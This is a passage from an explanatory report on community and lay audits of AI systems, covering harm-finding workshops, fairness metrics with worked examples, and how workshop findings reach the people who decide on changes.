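BM25 had an NDCG score of 0.09, and MonoT5 scored 1, the maximum. But participants noticed that the doctors MonoT5 listed were mostly European men. One sticky note reads, "All dead? All men?" NDCG doesn't measure this because its formula doesn't include gender or nationality, so ten famous male doctors score the same as five men and five women who are equally relevant.

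This is good evidence against relying on relevance scores alone, but much weaker evidence that experts would have missed the skew. Experts also have measures of exposure, which compare how prominently a ranking shows different groups, and an expert using them would probably have found the same skew. The Wikipedia articles in the workshops even came from the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a research programme for testing whether search systems treat groups fairly. The participants also had a hint, because the facilitators had first shown them a search for "chemist" whose results lacked women and ethnic diversity.

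When participants thought beyond a single search, they also worried that people who repeatedly see Western sources come to accept a narrow view of the world. They wanted to know where the articles came from, too. One participant with experience in education remembered teaching students to check who was behind a website, using the example of a page about Nelson Mandela that turned out to belong to the Ku Klux Klan. Another tried a version of the search tool with filters and an automatic fairness setting and compared it to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". A filter at the end can't restore articles about women that never reached the ranking program.

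*All Eyes on the Ranker* sorts the concerns into four groups: effects on what people believe, missing or uniform perspectives, problems in the underlying system, and wider social effects such as political polarisation. The last group is the hardest to assess. People can reasonably suspect that biased search results increase polarisation, but a short session with two queries can't show that these programs do so.

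### What participants overlook

The researchers also planted a manipulated result in the search workshops. They took the biography of Helen Keaney, which normally came 17th in a search for the painkiller Tylenol, and added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. MonoT5 then placed it in the top five, the only results participants saw. The participants initially accepted the ranking, even though they knew they were there to audit the system. They became suspicious only after the facilitators repeatedly asked them to look more closely. One then noticed that the summary listed Tylenol twice among the brands Keaney had advertised.

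The researchers explain this by saying that participants had come to trust MonoT5 after it did well on the earlier search. This is plausible, but every group saw the tasks in the same order, so tiredness or the difficulty of the trap could also explain the result. A group that started with the Tylenol search would have been a useful comparison. Facilitators can guard against misplaced trust by telling participants that at least one result may be wrong.

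Local experience doesn't guarantee that people will spot a harm either. Some teachers in one of the Hawaiʻi workshops saw no bias in the pineapple problem. The same group had never heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't tell that the AI-generated picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop said that many teachers newly arrived from the mainland would use such output without questioning it. "Teachers in Hawaiʻi" is therefore too broad a category for recruiting people who can judge how AI output depicts Hawaiian culture.

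In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often people miss groups that an AI system might harm. They recruited 110 people through the website Prolific to assess government AI systems, such as those for allocating housing or detecting immigration fraud. Each person assessed up to three of 13 scenarios alone and online, so this was a survey rather than a workshop. Participants ticked the groups each system might harm, and the researchers compared the answers with their own list.

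Participants found, on average, 51.6% of the groups that the researchers expected. In 81.5% of cases, they ticked at least one expected group, but this result is less informative because it is easy to achieve by luck. If there are 12 groups to choose from and the researchers expect four, someone who ticks three at random will hit at least one of the four about 75% of the time. When the researchers expected risks related to race or national origin, participants found them at least 86% of the time. The figure was 50% for gender, 43% for age and only 29% for parents.

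An example shown beforehand may have influenced these answers. Participants saw how Eric, a fictional social worker concerned with housing and jobs, would assess a hiring system. Everyone then named at least one expected group in the housing scenario, but only 29.6% did in a scenario about evaluating educational content.

Participants' ratings of risk also followed the researchers' only loosely. When the researchers rated a scenario one point more severe on a five-point scale, participants rated it 0.14 points riskier on average. Answers to general questions about fairness were even less dependable. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that it should focus only on its main goals and not consider them, so at least 39% must have agreed with both statements. This is another reason to ask about concrete cases, as the CoFAIR workshops did.

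The main weakness of the comparison is that it treated the researchers' own list as the correct answer. It counted any group that participants named but the list omitted as a mistake, so the study could not have found a harm that the experts missed. For example, some participants expected some of the 13 systems to put people at risk because of their sexual orientation, but the researchers did not. One of those systems detects misinformation, and the queer attendees' example of health discussions that annotators label as harmful suggests that those participants may have been right.

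People can also see harms that aren't there, so a longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. In the *ECHO* study, whose participants were mostly students, some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

### Would experts have found the same harms?

Pranav and colleagues did not compare their session with an audit by experts alone, so they say they can't show that community audits find harms that technical audits miss. They claim only that the attendees' concerns are consistent with harms other researchers have documented. This makes the concerns more credible, but it also means that at least some experts already knew about them. The attendees were also AI specialists, so we can't tell how much their concerns came from their experience as queer people and how much from their training.

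Other studies come closer to comparing participants with experts. In the 2022 study *End-User Audits*, 17 people without technical training examined a popular model for detecting toxic comments. They found problems that earlier formal audits had found, along with others that had received less attention. For instance, the model missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. This is encouraging because the participants and the earlier auditors looked at the same kind of failure. But the earlier auditors had their own aims and methods, and might have found the veiled hate if they had looked for it.

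In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), 17 young people tested image generators and wrote reports, which the researchers then checked. One report compared pictures of girls playing sports, who were young and alone, with pictures of muscular, often shirtless men playing together. The researchers agreed with that report and with most of the others. This shows that young people can produce findings that experts accept, but the experts might have made the same findings themselves.

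In *Learning AI Auditing* (2025), 14 teenagers spent two weeks auditing the model behind a TikTok tool for making video filters. They raised age-related biases, which professional audits seldom cover. This is evidence that outsiders look for different problems than professionals do, but it doesn't show that an expert auditing this model would have missed the age-related ones.

The belief that experts miss a lot comes partly from experience with finished products. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that formal audits often fail to find serious problems that users notice quickly, and cites product teams who audited their systems thoroughly and were still surprised by complaints. However, a popular product may have millions of users trying it in different ways for months, while a workshop has about a dozen people for two hours. The argument therefore supports reading complaints carefully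 at least as much as it supports holding workshops. Participants in the health workshops did name impacts missing from published taxonomies, but this doesn't show that experts would miss them, since a specialist who studied SPARRA closely might have gone beyond those taxonomies too.

A convincing test would need at least three groups to examine the same system separately, with the same information and the same amount of time. For SPARRA, these could be one group of patients and two groups of specialists. The second specialist group is needed because any new group will probably find something the first one missed. Suppose the patients add nine harms to the first specialists' list. If the second specialists add only two, the patients' experience probably made a difference, but if they add eight, it may not have made much.

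The overlap between the lists would also give a rough estimate of how many harms both groups missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose the specialists list 20 harms, the patients list 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The patients found half of the specialists' harms. If their 15 are also half of all harms, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so both groups missed about five. The number missed is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the obvious harms first.

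Finally, someone would have to judge which harms are real and how serious they are, without knowing who proposed them. *ECHO* recommends expert assessment of this kind but leaves it to future studies. The choice of judges would matter as much as the choice of participants. A panel of AI specialists who had never seen an ʻohe kāpala would probably find nothing wrong with the picture of one.

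## Can participants' concerns be turned into tests of fairness?

To test a fairness concern, someone has to decide which groups to compare, what to count and how large a gap is acceptable. The SPARRA participants found this difficult. In three studies of credit rating, people without AI expertise had better software and a researcher to help them, and most produced tests a computer could run. But a test that runs may still not measure the harm its author was worried about.

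### Three metrics and one example

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 20 popular fairness metrics. Three are enough to show how much the choice of metric matters. Suppose a system predicts each patient's risk of an emergency admission, and a nurse phones the patients it flags as high-risk.

Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the same only among patients who later go into hospital. A group's calibration gap is its average predicted risk minus the share of the group who go into hospital, so a negative gap means the scores are too low. In the formulas, P(flagged | group A) is the share of group A that the system flags.

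- Demographic parity difference = P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B)
- Equal opportunity difference = P(flagged | admitted, group A) − P(flagged | admitted, group B)
- Calibration gap for group A = mean predicted risk in group A − observed admission rate in group A

The ideal result is zero in each case. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from SPARRA. In each group of 100 patients, the system gives 20 people a risk of 30% and the other 80 a risk of 5%, for an average of 10%. It flags the 20 with the higher score.

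| | Low access to care | Everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Patients flagged | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0 points |
| Patients admitted | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10 points |
| Admitted patients whom the system had flagged | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | −20 points |
| Calibration gap | −10 points | 0 points | −10 points |

The system passes the test of equal average scores that the SPARRA participants proposed, and it also satisfies demographic parity. Yet it underestimates the low-access group's risk by 10 points, and 12 of the 20 patients from that group who end up in hospital never get a call. Checking either equal opportunity or the calibration gap reveals the problem.

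Now suppose the team corrects the scores, so that 60 low-access patients have a risk of 30% and 40 have a risk of 5%. The average rises to 20%, which matches the admission rate, and the calibration gap disappears. If 18 of the 20 admissions are among the flagged patients, the system now finds 90% of this group's admissions, compared with 60% in the other group. Equal opportunity fails by 30 points in the opposite direction, and demographic parity by 40. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, note that key definitions of fairness are incompatible, so a team has to decide which kind of error matters most.

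The calibration gap has weaknesses too. If the system gave everyone in the second group the same 10% risk, the gap would still be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the nurse decide whom to phone. Small groups are also hard to test. In a group of ten patients with a true risk of 10% each, two or more will go into hospital about a quarter of the time by chance, so two admissions wouldn't show that the scores were too low.

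Facilitators can catch a poor metric early by trying it on a small invented case in which the harm occurs. If the SPARRA participants had worked through the table, which requires no formulas, they would have seen their test pass when it should have failed.

### Negotiating a shared metric

For *EARN Fairness*, the researchers recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 as decision subjects. Each person attended a one-hour individual session and was due to attend a one-hour team session, for a £20 voucher. The participants examined a model that labels people as good or bad credit risks and was right about 76% of the time. The researchers had trained it on the German Credit dataset, a popular research collection of 1,000 cases with 20 features describing each person, such as age, job and savings.

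In the individual sessions, participants used software that explained eight metrics through charts and individual cases. Their favourites were:

- conditional statistical parity (seven people), which compares how often groups get a good rating among people who match on a relevant feature, such as their job
- counterfactual fairness (six), which here means that the rating stays the same if someone changes only a protected feature, such as gender, in the record
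- consistency (five), which means that an applicant gets the same rating as the most similar applicants.

Two participants ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although Luo and colleagues describe it as the most widely used metric in fairness research. The SPARRA participants, who started with hardly any examples, mostly proposed some form of parity. The systems and the people differed, but the contrast suggests that lay people's preferences depend a good deal on which alternatives they have seen.

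Participants also found flaws in the popular metrics. One objected to conditional statistical parity because credit history and employment depend partly on age. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a long credit history and nobody else. If 80 of 100 older applicants have one but only 10 of 100 younger applicants do, the approval rates are 80% and 10%. Yet the metric shows no gap, because it compares only people with similar histories. Another participant noticed that changing someone's age in the record made little difference to the model's result, even though results for the two age groups clearly differed. Counterfactual fairness can miss such a gap when other features account for it.

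The researchers then formed three teams of people with different preferences and asked each team for a unanimous decision. One person did not attend, which left 17.

The first team voted to narrow the list to two metrics, then split three against three. It settled on conditional statistical parity for checking groups, with counterfactual fairness as a second check when an individual complains. In the second team, everyone explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result, so it combined conditional statistical parity with both of the individual metrics. Two members dominated the third team's debate, and the team decided to apply counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity afterwards.

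All three teams agreed, but only by combining metrics. Requiring unanimity encourages this, since adding another metric is an easy way to end an argument. The disagreement will return as soon as a model passes one metric and fails another. The first team's solution is the most practical because it specifies when to use each metric, though it relies on rejected applicants knowing that they can complain. Organisers could test an agreement by showing the team two models that each pass a different metric and asking which one the bank should use.

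### Whom to protect, and how strictly

The same researchers later let participants make more of the decisions that experts usually make. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people for individual sessions of nearly two hours, again about credit rating. Participants chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, ranked them, matched each to a metric and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept. The analysis covers 26 of the participants.

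Experts who use this dataset typically check age, gender and foreign-worker status. Participants chose about six features to check on average, and at least one person chose each of the 20 features except the credit amount. Fifteen people wanted to check whether the model treated applicants with and without a telephone number on record differently, 12 chose the number of dependents and ten chose the purpose of the loan. One participant called the use of telephone numbers "nonsense". An expert who tests only legally protected features would not check any of these three features.

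Twenty of the 26 participants also rejected the common practice of using one metric for everything, choosing different metrics for different features. Again, nobody chose demographic parity. For foreign workers, the most common choice was equalised odds, which requires equal opportunity and also that people who don't qualify have the same chance of wrongly getting a good rating in each group. For age, the most common choice was counterfactual fairness, which makes sense if participants thought age should have no effect on an applicant's rating.

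Ten participants changed their priorities after they had chosen their metrics. Nine reordered their lists and one replaced credit history with age. Eight of the nine moved only one feature, but most of the moves were within the top three. A team that can test only two or three features should therefore ask participants to rank the features again at the end of the session.

Participants set strict limits, averaging 3.2% for equalised odds on foreign-worker status and 6% for counterfactual fairness on age. Luo and colleagues compare these limits with a common industry allowance of about 10% and with a US legal benchmark, under which one group's success rate should be at least 80% of another's.

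The legal benchmark is a ratio, so whether a 5-point limit on the gap in approval rates is stricter than the benchmark depends on the rates themselves. If a bank approves 50% of men, the benchmark requires it to approve at least 40% of women, which allows a gap of 10 points. If it approves 10% of men, it must approve at least 8% of women, which allows a gap of 2 points. The 5-point limit would be stricter than the benchmark in the first case and more lenient in the second.

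Each pairing's average also comes from only a few people. Participants gave up nothing by setting a strict limit, whereas a bank might have to accept more defaults or approve fewer loans to meet it. Very strict limits are also hard to check. In a group of 40 people, one decision changes the approval rate by 2.5 points, so a model could fail a 3-point limit because of two unusual applicants.

The researchers left four people out of the analysis because their idea of fairness didn't fit the task. These four wanted the bank to judge applicants on their ability to repay, so they cared about which information the model used rather than how its results differed between groups. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of outcomes, but a company that did the same would discard a legitimate concern because its software had no way to record it.

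### Rules about what the model may use

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* describes a study that allowed for this kind of concern. Its 18 participants said in their own words what fairness meant to them before seeing cards that explained eight existing metrics. They then used a prototype to turn their ideas into criteria. When the prototype couldn't express an idea, a researcher helped structure it and wrote the code during the session. The participants created 47 criteria.

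| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Unskilled workers with good credit are as likely as other people with good credit to get a good rating |
| Several existing metrics together | 8 | Changing a person's gender leaves the rating the same, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | The model wrongly gives a bad rating to few people with good credit |
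| A rule about the model's inputs | 18 | The model does not use gender, foreign-worker status or telephone |

Some of these criteria would work better as fairness tests than others. The example of a new measure covers a serious error but doesn't compare groups. As with the image filter and the drag performers' pictures, a low overall error rate could hide a much higher rate for one group. A facilitator could fix this by asking which group would experience the mistake most often.

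Rules about inputs are the easiest to check, because a developer only has to look at the model's features and their weights. But the developer learns little about the results this way. Simson and colleagues point out that removing race or sex from a model doesn't necessarily make it fairer. Other features can carry much of the same information, as credit history does for age.

The two approaches can also conflict. One participant asked why the bank needed to collect gender at all. If the bank stops collecting it, nobody can check whether women with good credit get worse ratings than men. The same participant accepted that there might be statistical reasons for collecting it, so a reasonable compromise might be to keep gender out of the model, store it separately and let only the people who run the fairness tests see it.

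Thirteen participants set priorities among their criteria. Eight of them required a certain number of criteria to pass, including two who required all of them to. A rule such as "two out of three" is convenient, but a system can meet it while failing the most important criterion. Teams that use such a rule should first decide whether any criterion is compulsory.

Afterwards, the participants scored an average of 88.9 out of 100 on a short quiz about fairness concepts. This supports the idea that the SPARRA participants' difficulties had a lot to do with the format. But each session took about 95 minutes, so individual sessions for a group of 12 would take about 19 hours of facilitation, and the facilitator would need to be able to code.

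### Choosing among thousands of models

Developers make many other decisions that affect fairness, often without noticing. Simson and colleagues asked the public about eight of them, using a hypothetical system that predicts whether people in the United States have public health insurance. Such a system could help officials decide where to run information campaigns.

Four of the decisions concerned the model: which racial and ethnic groups to include in the training data, whether to use race and sex as features, how to process income, and whether to use a simple or complex model. With 511 possible selections of groups, four options each for features and income, and two kinds of model, there were 16,352 possible models. The other four decisions concerned evaluation and allowed 48 strategies, so the researchers calculated 784,896 scores. The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to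 1. A dishonest developer could therefore make a system appear much fairer just by changing how fairness is measured.

The researchers recruited 517 people, mostly through a music website where visitors could also guess which songs were made by AI. About half chose to include all racial and ethnic groups in the training data. The most popular evaluation strategy also covered the whole population and compared every group, instead of merging all minorities into one. Many published studies merge them, so the participants' choices were better than common research practice.

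Participants split almost evenly over the fairness metric. One option, equivalent to equal opportunity, compared groups by sensitivity, the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies. The other compared them by precision, the share of people labelled as insured who are insured. With a split this close, a developer can't use the result to choose a metric and shouldn't present either one as the public's choice. Simson and colleagues reported both metrics.

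The second most popular choice of training data was to include only people who identify as White. The researchers suspect their introductory text may have influenced this answer. Participants were also more likely to include a group if they belonged to it. Whatever the explanation, some options should not be open to a majority vote, including removing a minority from the data.

The most popular models balanced accuracy and fairness well, but this is only weak evidence that the participants understood the decisions. The most popular combination was to keep all groups, use all features, choose the complex model and leave income unchanged. Someone who thinks "more information is better" would choose the same options. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, and the researchers did not check their understanding in detail.

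The researchers suggest letting participants rule out the options they find unacceptable and leaving developers to choose among the rest, which would suit a workshop well. Most people can object to training a health system on only one racial group without understanding 16,352 models. The researchers also advise teams to decide beforehand how they will use the answers and to tell the participants.

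### The Open University's choice

In practice, experts often choose the metrics themselves. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report from the UK government's science and technology department, describes how the Open University did this for OU Analyse. The system supports more than 200,000 students by predicting how they will do and alerting their tutors.

The Open University's *RAI framework outputs V0.1* (2024) lists six candidate metrics. The project team considered the kinds and seriousness of the system's errors, as well as awarding gaps, which The Open University's *Closing the gap* describes as unexplained differences in final grades between groups, such as disabled and non-disabled students. The team chose equal opportunity and statistical parity difference, also called demographic parity difference. Using these metrics, it found varying amounts of gender and disability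 bias across the university's modules.

The two metrics suit different purposes. If disabled students are more likely than other students to need help, a system that makes no mistakes will meet equal opportunity but show a parity difference, as in the example of SEEK's badge. Sending fewer alerts about disabled students would remove the difference but leave some of them without help. The parity difference is therefore useful here for tracking unequal need, but harmful as a target.

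The team's choice of positive outcome also matters. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2021) defines equal opportunity by comparing predictions for students who succeed, which detects overly pessimistic predictions. For tutor alerts, missing a student who needs help is probably worse, and a team that cares most about this error should compare predictions for students who struggle.

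Other specialists have reached a different conclusion about similar systems, so leaving the decision to experts doesn't make it neutral. The review in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) favours equalised odds over demographic parity and some other metrics.

Students in the Open University project helped create a dashboard that shows them the predictions about them, and they gave feedback in focus groups. In similar sessions, the team could ask students about the metrics without mentioning formulas: "Is it worse to miss a student who needs help, or to send an alert about one who doesn't?" If students mainly worry about missed students, equal opportunity is a good match. If they mainly worry about unnecessary alerts, the team should compare false alarms between groups. If they worry about both, it should use equalised odds. The question takes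 a few minutes, and the answers give the team a reason for its choice that it can explain to others.

### When nobody has the data

Many concerns are clear enough to test, but the organisation hasn't collected the data needed. The SPARRA participants' top harm had this problem, because the data contain neither income nor employment status. Teams can work around missing data in several ways.

A team can look for a feature it already has that is closer to the cause of the harm. Researchers at King's College London examined a model for predicting cardiac arrests in hospital, using more than 10,000 patient records. According to DSIT, they found that the model performed worse for patients with shorter records. The SPARRA participants feared something very similar, and the researchers could test for it without knowing anyone's income. After they changed the model, its performance was stable across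 records of different lengths.

An NHS team could similarly calculate SPARRA's calibration gap separately for patients with thin and full records. A gap would be strong evidence of a problem. But the team could find no gap and still miss the harm, because overestimates of risk for healthy people who rarely need a doctor could cancel out underestimates for ill people who can't get an appointment.

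A team can also test a system with invented cases. To test hiring tools, Coefficient Systems, a UK company, had a language model write eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, with different names to suggest different ethnic groups and genders. Several language models then ranked the CVs 200 times for each job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job. This method resembles the counterfactual fairness that many credit-rating participants preferred, and requires no personal data from real applicants.

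The same idea could work for medical records with few entries. A team could copy the records of patients who see their doctors often, delete most of the entries and calculate the scores again. If the scores fall sharply, missing information alone can make a sick patient look healthy. This would show whether the participants' explanation is plausible, but not how many people the problem affects.

Another option is a proxy, such as the average income in a patient's neighbourhood. Proxies are easy to obtain but can be wrong about individuals, since some poor people live in rich areas. Asking volunteers for their income would be more accurate, but would probably miss many of the patients who rarely see a doctor.

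Sometimes an organisation has the data needed for a fairness test but won't share them. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes journalists' attempts to get information about risk-scoring at Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, which refused even to provide information it had already published in its annual reports. A supervisory body had concluded in 2018 that the agency's model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", but the agency disagreed. Workshop participants can define an excellent test and still be unable to run it, so organisers should settle access to the data before recruiting them.

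### When a number is not the answer

Some concerns about procedure can be tested against ordinary service standards, without a fairness metric. These standards are much easier to explain than equalised odds. For example, the queer attendees who examined an image filter wanted to know which rule a removed picture had broken and to get a prompt answer if they complained. A platform could measure what share of its removal notices name a rule and how long people wait for a reply, then compare both figures between groups.

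Other concerns arise after the system produces its result. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness metrics usually simplify richer philosophical ideas about equality, so satisfying one does not always spread benefits and burdens equally. A nurse might phone the same share of future hospital patients in both groups, but patients who can't take time off work may be unable to attend the appointment she offers. The system would meet equal opportunity without giving both groups the same help. To detect this, the health service would have to ask patients what happened after the calls.

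Metrics are least useful when people object to the purpose of a system. Measuring a calibration gap, for example, doesn't address the concern of a patient who doesn't want the health service to score her. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which advised the projects in DSIT's report, starts with questions closer to this objection. It asks whether there is a clear problem to solve and whether only an AI system can solve it. The commission treats these as fairness considerations, partly because the answers affect whether an organisation can justify using people's personal data.

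Part of that question can be tested. The health service could compare SPARRA with a simpler rule, such as phoning everyone over 80 who went into hospital last year. If, for the same number of calls, SPARRA finds 60 of every 100 people who will need emergency care and the simpler rule finds 55, the patient's objection looks quite strong, because scoring everyone brings only a small benefit. If the simpler rule finds just 20, giving up the scores would mean missing 40 more of every 100. She might still object, and the comparison wouldn't prove her wrong, but it would make the disagreement clearer.

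## How do workshop results reach project leaders, and do they change anything?

A workshop can produce a sensible ranking and a good fairness test without changing the system. A participant's written concern usually passes through several people before a developer changes anything, and most of those people were not at the workshop. The project leader, who has the authority to change, delay or stop the project, may see only a page or two of the results.

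### From a sticky note to an answer

The table follows one worry about the invented hiring tool that marks down people who stammer. Everyone involved means well.

| Step | The worry at this step | Who controls the step | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw note | "It counts my pauses. I stammer, so I pause in every sentence, and I've stopped applying." | The participant | Anything he didn't feel safe writing |
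| Merged harm | "The tool penalises the way people speak." | The facilitator | The pauses, and the fact that he gave up |
| Ranked list | Third of seven | The voters, and whoever chose the voting rule | How serious the harm is for him |
| Recommendation | "Review speech features for possible bias." | Whoever writes the report | The people affected and any disagreement |
| Decision | "Agreed, when resources allow." | The project leader | The deadline |
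| Change | A notice tells applicants that they can ask for extra time | The developers or an outside supplier | The remedy |
| Report back | "Your feedback has helped us improve the tool." | Often nobody in particular | The chance to object |

Each version is a defensible summary of the one before, but the final change doesn't help the applicant. He will still pause even with extra time, and the tool will still count the pauses. He could have explained this in a minute if someone had shown him the notice before it went live.

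Facilitators can prevent many of the early losses by numbering the notes and keeping the numbers in the final report. A project leader who reads "Review speech features for possible bias" can then look up note 14 and find out about the pauses. The later losses are harder to prevent, because the leader and the developers have budgets and deadlines that the facilitator doesn't control.

The last step often fails because the staff who lead a consultation may not belong to the product team, so they never learn what happened to the results. Lindsey Andersen of BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, describes this problem in *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside for organisations that consult people about AI. She recommends regular contact between these staff and the engineers. Organisers could also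 book the report-back meeting before the first workshop, so that somebody has to prepare for it.

### What a recommendation should contain

A better recommendation about the hiring tool would fit on half a page.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | The tool gives applicants who stammer low scores because it counts their pauses. They may lose interviews for jobs they could do, or stop applying. |
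| Who raised it | A job-seeker who stammers (note 14). He rated likelihood and impact at 5 out of 5. |
| Dissent | The other four job-seekers rated both at 2. Two of them wanted the employer to deal first with rejections that come without a reason. |
| Proposed change | Remove pauses from the score. Until then, a recruiter watches the interview of every applicant who says he stammers. |
| Check | Two copies of the same interview, one with longer pauses, get the same score. |
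| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can stop using the score |
| Dates | A written answer by 1 March, and the change in place by 1 June |

The check works as an acceptance criterion, so a developer knows when the work is done. The owner should be one person with enough authority to act. If the employer bought the tool from a supplier, the head of recruitment can't remove the pauses herself, but she can refuse to use the scores until the supplier does.

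The report should include the dissent, even though it gives a reluctant leader a reason to do nothing. She will probably hear the same objection from her own staff, and a report that hides it will then look unreliable. She also learns from the dissent that four of the five participants did not share this worry, which she needs to know when she compares it with other worries. The row on who raised the harm needs more care because it identifies one man, so the facilitator should ask whether he minds.

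The date for the leader's answer matters at least as much as the date for the change, because she may have good reasons to refuse. For example, she might already plan to drop the tool in May. ECNL and SocietyInside advise organisations to record which suggestions they reject and to tell participants why. Their guide cites research which found that people don't expect an organisation to adopt every view, but that explanations are crucial to their trust.

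### What developers find useful

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what kind of report developers can act on. They asked 45 students at a US university to look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. The students worked alone for 40 minutes on a website with worked examples and a report form, and could then discuss one another's reports on a forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports and 62 comments. Ten industry practitioners who evaluate generative AI, mostly at large US companies, reviewed the reports in interviews. The study used neither user stories nor a prioritisation board.

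The practitioners particularly valued the answers on the form about why the student found the images harmful, and to whom. They also liked a tick box for harms that affected the student personally or someone the student knew. One practitioner said this would give a report more weight without the company having to collect details about people's identities. Three practitioners wanted students to rate how severe each harm was, to help prioritise fixes.

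About three quarters of the reports compared the results of different descriptions. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Developers can also easily repeat such a comparison. Workshop participants could similarly attach two contrasting cases to a harm, like the paired loan applications in the CoFAIR workshops.

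Dozens of the reports were hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the form did not ask how someone might use the images. A stereotyped picture of a nurse probably does more harm in a school textbook than in a private message. A workshop on a system with a known purpose, such as SPARRA, largely avoids this problem.

Several practitioners said they would prioritise reports that surprised other students. One said that surprise predicts how people will react if someone posts the images on social media. Deng and colleagues object that this protects the company's reputation more than the people in the images. Prioritising by surprise also favours new harms over familiar ones. If an image generator has always drawn cleaners as women, the stereotype will surprise few people, but it may be doing more damage than a strange new error.

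The researchers also paid 84 people online to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could see why the student found the result harmful. Everyone on the research team understood a few reports that most of the checkers did not, and the researchers suspect that the students who wrote them belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. If only one checker in ten has the background to recognise a problem, and a report passes when at least two of three randomly chosen checkers recognise it, the report will fail about 97% of the time. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask the author for more explanation before discarding the report.

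The practitioners could imagine using such reports, but none of them was working on Stable Diffusion for this study, so their approval doesn't show whether a company would spend money on a fix. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that, with a system like theirs, practitioners still decide whether to act.

In another project, the developers took part in the consultation and then used its results. *Towards Inclusive AI System Development for Disease Risk Prediction* (Shopland, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes PHASE IV AI, a European project to give AI developers access to larger pools of health data without identifying patients. The researchers interviewed groups of medical professionals, software developers and decision-makers from small and medium-sized companies, online and in hybrid sessions. They extracted user stories from the interviews, refined and prioritised them, and passed them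 to the project's developers.

This approach suits busy doctors because talking is much quicker than writing the stories themselves. However, the researchers then control the wording as well as the merging, so the doctors should see the stories before the developers do. The groups that Shopland and colleagues list also don't include patients, whose data the system would use. A doctor can say what makes a prediction useful but may not know what patients would refuse to let their records be used for.

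### Managers in the room

Leaders who attend the workshop don't have to rely on a summary. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka tried this approach in *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, with 26 practitioners at two English organisations that were working with machine learning tools. Ten came from an adult social services department, including its director, several managers and the data staff. The other 16 came from a network of family doctors' practices and included doctors, pharmacists and an occupational therapist. No patients or social services clients took part.

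The participants received 11 printed cards, each describing a known problem with machine learning in care, such as disrupted workflows or inconsistent data. They discussed the cards and placed them on a board by likelihood and severity. In the second half, small groups were supposed to plan countermeasures for the most serious problems by choosing from a list the researchers had prepared. The workshops did not use user stories.

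At the social services department, the board's axes were labelled only "low" and "high", so people weren't sure whether they could place a card in between. They also disagreed about what severity meant. One participant said some people had thought about the project's success and others about the organisation's reputation, neither of which is the same as harm to a client. A leader might therefore think the ranking shows the greatest dangers to the public, when it partly reflects risks to the project. Facilitators can prevent this by writing "severe for whom?" at the top of the board and agreeing on an answer.

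Most participants at the department found the ready-made countermeasures too prescriptive. The director said the list "stifled any kind of wider creative thinking", although he had found the ready-made problems very helpful. Many organisations have the same problems with data, but each needs countermeasures that fit its own staff and budget. Reinmund and colleagues have since changed the exercise so that participants sketch eight ideas of their own in eight minutes before they look at the list. The researchers have not yet tried the new version in a workshop.

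The doctors' practices had less time and never reached the second half. They spent 47 minutes on three cards, while the department got through all 11 in 105 minutes. One participant from the practices complained that the exercise "got everyone riled up and then went away". He was one of only two people the researchers interviewed there, but his complaint makes sense. Organisers with 90 minutes would do better to take one harm through to a recommendation than to rank ten harms.

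Direct contact seemed to affect the people in charge. After the workshop, the director said his department was thinking much harder about the data sharing it would need before using the tool more widely. Two of his colleagues said they had discussed the countermeasures in later meetings, and staff began to include these countermeasures in the project's plans. At the doctors' practices, a man helping to introduce the tool met for the first time with a clinical team that used it. Their criticism of the tool and low confidence in it surprised him.

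There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Staff may say less when the director is listening, and the lead researcher already had long-standing relationships with both organisations. The researchers did no long-term follow-up, so nobody knows whether the plans lasted beyond the next budget. Some participants doubted they could carry out the plans alone because they depended on partners such as regional health service teams. One pointed out that a partner may have a lot of influence over a problem but gain nothing from solving it. If a recommendation needs a partner's help, someone at that partner organisation should therefore also be responsible for it.

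### A report without a promise

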